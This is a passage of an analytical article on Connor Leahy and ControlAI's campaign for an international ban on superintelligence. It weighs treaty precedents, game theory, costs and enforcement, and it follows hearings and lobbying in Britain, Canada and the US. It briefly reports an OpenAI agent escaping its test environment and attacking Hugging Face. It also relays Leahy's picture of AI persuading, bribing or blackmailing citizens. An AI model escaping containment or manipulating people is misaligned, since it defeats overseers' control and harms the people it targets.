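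The missile treaty comes closer to what he wants because it included on-site inspections and eliminated a whole class of weapons. But it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Nuclear agreements in general have slowed the spread of the bomb without stopping it, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired it. That record counts as a success because the world has survived nine nuclear powers, but on Leahy's premises, an AI agreement that left nine owners of uncontrollable superintelligence would be a complete failure.

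He told the Canadian MPs that the nuclear comparison breaks down for finished models. Uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build and hide, and data centres share some of these properties, but a finished model is a computer file that anyone can copy. This is why he emphasises stopping development. History supports him better on that point than on the likelihood of full compliance. The precedents suggest that a treaty could delay development by years, perhaps many, but give little reason to expect it to hold forever without a breach.

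### Whether anyone gains by building first

A Conservative MP asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed outside the treaty. Alfour answered that everyone would lose, including the country that builds the system, and Leahy made the same point, saying "There is no winning".

A weaker claim is enough for his case for a treaty. Suppose two equally matched powers each think there is a 30% chance of controlling a superintelligence. If both race, each has a 15% chance of dominating, a 15% chance of living under the other, and a 70% chance of catastrophe. If only one builds, it has a 30% chance of dominating, and both still face the 70% chance of catastrophe. If neither builds, nobody takes the risk. A government that cares about survival prefers that neither builds, provided it believes the other side is really stopping. If it doesn't believe that, racing looks better than stopping alone,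 because the risk of catastrophe is the same and it might win.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. Cooperation is stable once the parties trust each other, so inspections could make a great difference. But if leaders thought the chance of control was 95%, some would prefer to build alone while their rivals kept the treaty, and inspectors would then have to catch violators with a strong incentive to cheat.

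Alfour also conceded that before superintelligence there is "an actual race", in which stronger systems bring large benefits to whoever has them. This weakens "no winning" more than Leahy's critics seem to have noticed, because every country gains by getting close to superintelligence and, according to Leahy, nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Leahy does not want to give up AI altogether. He told the MPs that he enjoys current products and wants more powerful applications. For ordinary systems, he favours making developers liable for harm instead of blaming users. His model is nuclear power, which he thinks became safe and useful through decades of regulation and safety engineering.

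How much the ban would sacrifice depends on how many of AI's potential benefits require superintelligence. If specialised systems can find new drugs and materials, the loss is modest. If the biggest advances come from general systems that can also do AI research, the precursor rules would restrict those systems directly, and people would die of diseases that a faster programme might have cured. Leahy can reply that a delay loses some of those benefits for a time, while extinction loses all of them permanently. That reply is strong if the risk of extinction is anything like 33%, but it would be a poor reason to delay a cure for cancer if the risk is one in a million, the lower end of expert forecasts.

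Another objection is that whoever enforces the ban becomes too powerful. Some opponents fear that a few governments or companies will have superintelligence and everybody else will have none, and they would rather spread the technology as widely as possible. Leahy shares part of this fear. In the Senate hearing he compared the big AI companies to rogue nation-states that want power and control as well as money. But he thinks that wide distribution also gives the technology to the few people who would use it to kill, and that nobody can own a superintelligence if nobody can control one.

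On this point the ban improves on the 2023 plans because it applies to everyone. Those plans would have given one consortium a monopoly on work above the compute cap, which others would have had reason to seize. The ban does require close surveillance of computing, though, and Alfour has suggested, as a personal opinion, that countries should consider national firewalls. Governments have used firewalls for censorship, so people who worry about state power have reason to ask for limits on the inspectors too.

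### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Guillaume Verdon makes the broadest case against any halt. Under the name Beff Jezos, he co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), which the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible. He and Leahy debated for nearly three hours on Tim Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode released on 3 February 2024.

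Verdon's premises were that civilisation survives by growing and adapting, that competition drives both, and that too much law and centralised control would stifle them. Leahy held that competition works only within limits and that some technologies are too dangerous to leave to it.

Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) opened with whether any technology should be banned, according to its chapter list, then moved on to leaded petrol and a hypothetical method of destroying the universe. AI got its own chapter only after an hour, and open-source designs for F-16 fighter jets came up soon afterwards. These examples are difficult for an accelerationist, because anyone who would ban even one of them has accepted that bans can be right, and the argument is then about whether AI should be banned too. But nobody loses much by giving up leaded petrol, while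 AI could do an enormous amount of good, so agreeing to the easier bans doesn't commit anyone to banning AI.

The sharpest exchange was about force. According to the commentary *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Leahy said that society sets bounds on competition, backed by the state's monopoly on violence. Verdon objected to the wording during the debate but did not seem especially concerned. Afterwards he publicly accused Leahy of calling for violence. The commentary rejects the accusation because Leahy was describing how all law works, but it calls the remark a tactical mistake.

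The remark does show what they disagree about. A ban on superintelligence is a law that someone has to enforce against people who refuse to comply. Leahy accepted this openly in 2026, when he told the senators that only law enforcement and the military have the necessary force. Verdon worries about centralised control by exactly those institutions.

Each made a concession. Verdon briefly admitted that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake, which lets an opponent ask when growth should give way to them. Leahy said that their pictures of how the world works were quite similar. The commentary mostly sides with Leahy and accuses Verdon of switching between modest and extreme claims, so its praise of Verdon for asking Leahy excellent questions, many of which lack good answers, is more telling.

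### "Safe" superintelligence and the end of a ban

Some people who accept the danger would still prefer to build a superintelligence that is safe by design. A senator asked Leahy about one version, Geoffrey Hinton's idea of giving AI something like a maternal instinct. Leahy admires Hinton but saw no feasible way to do it soon, because scientists understand maternal instinct even less than they understand AI. He was also doubtful about using AI systems to police other AI systems. He thought there was good work on narrow problems but nothing adequate for a system smarter than people.

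Leahy would put the burden of proof on the builder. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor submits a safety case, a detailed argument that the design is safe, and the regulator checks it before granting a licence. Nobody knows how to write a safety case for superintelligence, and Leahy thinks companies and academics would try harder to find out if the law required one.

People who say they have a safe design can submit it to the regulator. That is a less convincing answer to people who say they need to build stronger systems to learn how to make them safe. EleutherAI once argued much the same about large language models, and it was probably right that researchers learn more from a real model than from speculation. Under the ban, researchers could study everything short of superintelligence, but they would have to guess how far their findings applied to it. If the regulator demanded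 proof of safety, the ban might never end.

If a ban did end, lifting it might be dangerous. Suppose that during a five-year ban the efficiency of algorithms and the stock of chips both doubled every year. When the ban ended, developers could train with about a thousand times as much effective compute as when it began. Progress that would otherwise have been gradual, giving people time to find mistakes, would come all at once. Lifting the limits in steps, with a new safety case at each one, could avoid this. Slowing the build-up of chips during the ban would also help, but Leahy told the senators that this is the one measure he does not support.

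## Taking the case to governments

Leahy was lobbying governments well before he left Conjecture. In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and AI companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. London Futurists' *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy* introduced him beforehand as one of the hundred or so people who would attend.

### Bletchley and deepfakes

Leahy did not expect much from the summit. In October he told the Guardian that the event risked ignoring systems more capable than people, and that if nobody controlled such systems, "the future belongs to them, not us". He was already working with ControlAI to persuade governments to pause the development of AGI. Conjecture also helped organise a public evening event before the summit, *AI summit talks navigating existential risk*, where the speakers included Leahy and the Conservative MP Sir Robert Buckland.

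The countries at Bletchley signed a declaration calling for a better understanding of AI risks, including loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library, they also commissioned an international report on AI safety, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test AI systems. Nobody agreed to a pause, so Leahy was right about the outcome he cared about most. But the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 models by January 2026. It had also warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", which gave Leahy's allies in Parliament an official source to quote. It still relies on AI companies to volunteer their models for testing.

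In 2024 Leahy proposed in TIME that governments take a smaller first step by regulating deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio and video that convincingly imitate real people. The public already understood this harm, he argued, and a law against deepfakes could establish that the companies supplying the technology are responsible for what it does. Lawmakers could then build on that principle when regulating more dangerous systems.

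A deepfake law can instead punish the person who makes the image. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who testified alongside Leahy in Canada in 2026, described a Canadian bill that would make it a crime to create and share intimate deepfakes. A legislator could vote for it without accepting any limit on AI developers, so it would do little to prepare the way for a ban on superintelligence.

### ControlAI and its campaign statement

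ControlAI is a nonprofit with close ties to Conjecture. Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's co-founder, told Canadian MPs that he had helped found ControlAI. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, was Conjecture's head of strategy and governance at the time of the Bletchley summit. Some accounts call Leahy a founder too, but in December 2025 he told the same MPs that he was an adviser. He became ControlAI's US Director in March 2026, as Conjecture wound down.

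ControlAI began briefing British legislators in late 2024, mostly by writing to people it had never met to ask for a meeting. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 politicians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. After a briefing, ControlAI asks the politician to sign a statement, then to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament. The aim, according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, is to build common knowledge of the extinction risk. Speaking up is less risky for a politician who knows that colleagues are worried too.

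*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment of the campaign. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they declare this conflict of interest. They report that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About three full-time staff did this work. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list are in Britain. These British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but the emails brought in only about five to ten of the signatures.

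The signatories agreed to less than Leahy wants, as the statement does not mention a ban. It notes that leading scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority, and says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. The governing Labour Party had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

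Supporters want different things. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister whom ControlAI features among its backers, asked in a January 2026 debate for a shared definition of AGI and better global coordination, but did not call for a ban. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's push for official recognition of the threat, wants "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as guardrails (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A former defence secretary argued in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, that superintelligence should be prohibited outright.

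The statement asks for less than a ban, which is in tension with Leahy's criticism of people who want AGI progress to stop but publicly ask for something milder. ControlAI can reply that its website openly calls for a prohibition and that the statement is only a first request. That is a fair defence against the charge of dishonesty, but it also means that the 125 signatures don't show support for a ban.

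### The House of Lords

Leahy's direct role in the House of Lords appears limited. He did not testify at the first hearing of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry, on 12 September, or when the committee met again a week later, and no known committee transcript shows him testifying. He could not speak in the two Lords debates of January 2026 because he is not a member of the House, but his colleagues at ControlAI helped some of the speakers prepare.

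Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for its support with his speech. He asked the government to recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (House of Lords, 2026). Leahy had made the same three requests of Canada five weeks earlier.

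Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that ministers took the risks seriously and were spending up to £15 million on research into keeping AI controllable. But he said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" by each sector's existing regulators. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether that exempted the developers of general AI. Leong answered that AI has many layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He did not accept any of Fairfax's three requests.

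In the House of Lords (2026), the debate on 29 January dealt directly with a halt. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Some speakers, including the Bishop of Hereford, supported the idea. Others accepted the danger but had doubts about a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate under President Trump. Lord Tarassenko had discussed the idea with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and concluded that it would be unenforceable. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop superintelligence first if Britain restricted its own work.

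Markham's objection applies to a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Tarassenko's is harder to answer, since an unenforceable treaty could leave Britain in much the same position as a one-sided moratorium. Supporters relied on historical precedents, sometimes carelessly. Clement-Jones said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol within two years, but not every country had ratified it until 2009.

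Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, offered no plan for a moratorium. She said the government was prepared to take further action on AI but that she could not speculate about legislation. She also argued that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and deploying AI, which is nearly the opposite of Leahy's view. Both debates were of a kind that ends without a vote, so neither could change the law.

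### Signatures and British law

ControlAI recruited quickly by the standards of British campaigns. lgonza compared it with eight others, three of which are especially useful here:

| Campaign | Supporters in Westminster | Time taken | Total staff | What supporters backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers, plus 32 politicians elsewhere in the UK | 16 months | 9–15 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
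| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | About 15, mostly volunteers | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 4–6 | A referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 120–150 | A binding climate law |

In Westminster alone, ControlAI gained about 70 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 45. ControlAI also started with an issue that few politicians had heard of, while Zero Hour began after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target. But only about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are MPs, and they make up roughly 7% of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge signed up nearly twice as many MPs in less time, though it had a familiar cause and a sympathetic press. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gained the support of 64% of MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

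During the campaign's first year, the government became less committed to binding regulation, the one measure that every signatory had asked for. According to the House of Lords Library, ministers said in March 2025 that they would consult on binding regulation for the most powerful models. By June they had reportedly put off a short AI bill in favour of a broader one in the next session of Parliament. In December Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". Britain still had no AI-specific legislation in January 2026.

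ControlAI had little access to the people making that decision. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. That makes the number of signatures more impressive, but the method is limited because backbenchers can sign statements and hold debates, while ministers largely control which bills become law.

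The campaign has come closest to legislation with an amendment that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted with ControlAI's help. In March 2026, he and a cross-party group of MPs proposed adding it to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May. The amendment would create the kind of off-switch that Leahy considers useful but expects to come too late.

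In July 2026 a new prime minister gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. Berger told Ahmed that this was significant. The change may help ControlAI reach ministers, but there is no evidence that the campaign caused it.

### Two Canadian hearings

Leahy testified before Canada's House of Commons ethics committee on 1 December 2025, alongside Alfour. He recommended that Canada publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, begin negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Canada.

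An MP named Sari asked whether the witnesses wanted to halt the development of AI or its use, since foreign companies build most of the systems Canadians rely on. They answered that they wanted to stop the development of superintelligence and keep ordinary applications. A Canadian ban would do little to stop this development if the companies closest to superintelligence are elsewhere. Its main value would be as an example to other countries, or as something to offer in negotiations.

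Another MP pointed out that Canada's AI strategy puts commercialisation first, and that the minister responsible had promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". A witness told the House of Commons committee that deregulating Ponzi schemes is also very profitable in the short term. Asked about Canada's AI safety institute, Leahy said that governments need non-partisan technical advice, but that business interests often corrupt such bodies because AI companies can offer the bodies' staff very lucrative jobs.

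In the next hour, the committee heard from Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who advises companies on AI. She preferred the British and Singaporean models, which rely on guidance and sector-specific rules, though she conceded that these would not necessarily stop anyone from developing AGI. Her proposals would be much easier to enact than Leahy's, but they mainly address the AI that businesses already use.

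Leahy testified by video to the Senate's transport and communications committee on 15 April 2026. He repeated his first two recommendations, but instead of a ban on Canadian soil, he asked the government to monitor the development of superintelligence closely and prepare detailed plans for different scenarios. Later in the hearing he said that trying to build superintelligence should still be illegal, but monitoring and planning were easier to agree to, and Canada could begin both without waiting for anyone else.

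The senators were alarmed, but not all of them were persuaded. Donna Dasko asked how AI could gain political control in a democracy. Leahy told her to imagine every citizen with a personal KGB agent who could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Training human agents is expensive, but a capable AI could be copied a million times. His answer explains how AI could influence voters on an enormous scale. But rival parties and governments would have such systems too, and Leahy did not say why one side's persuasion would win.

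Duncan Wilson said stopping companies in some countries would be like "squeezing Jell-O", because the work would move to places willing to take the risk. He asked how Canada could defend itself. Leahy described a global agreement with a right of self-defence as a last resort, but did not say what Canada could do alone. Paula Simons directed all her questions to Laidlaw, explaining that she did not believe in "the Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

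When another senator asked whether anyone in the world supported his proposals, Leahy told the Senate committee that his British colleagues had built a coalition of "over 100 members of Parliament" calling for binding regulation. This was an overstatement. Three weeks later, ControlAI had 125 supporters, of whom 93 were in Westminster, and about half of those 93 were unelected peers. The other supporters sat in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

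ControlAI has continued to work in Canada, where one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support ControlAI.

### Washington

Leahy told the senators that in his American work he mainly argued for his "trust-but-verify" agreement. He said he had spoken to many lawmakers from both parties, and that the main obstacle was that most had never heard of the problem, not that they disagreed about how serious it was.

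Britain offers some evidence against this explanation. Among politicians who did not already support ControlAI's campaign, about 48.5% signed its statement after a meeting. That is a very high rate for a small group with no contacts, and suggests that ignorance is a large part of the problem. But the rest heard the case and did not sign, even though the statement asked for much less than a ban. Tarassenko and several other peers also knew the arguments well and still thought a moratorium would fail. More briefings won't remove that doubt unless ControlAI can also explain how a ban would be enforced.

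The American operation was small when Leahy became US Director in March 2026. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. Much of that work must have taken place before he took over.

Two proposals close to Leahy's ideas appeared that summer. In July, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office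 of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the act would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

The second proposal contains almost everything Leahy has asked for. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The similarity between the bill and Leahy's requests does not show that he influenced it. Sanders cited alarming AI news and company leaders' admissions that they were losing control. Briefings may have made some offices more ready to respond to that news, though nobody has shown that they did.

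Neither proposal had much momentum in Congress. The day after Sanders's announcement, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were busy with other things and that the Senate would not return from its summer recess until 14 September.
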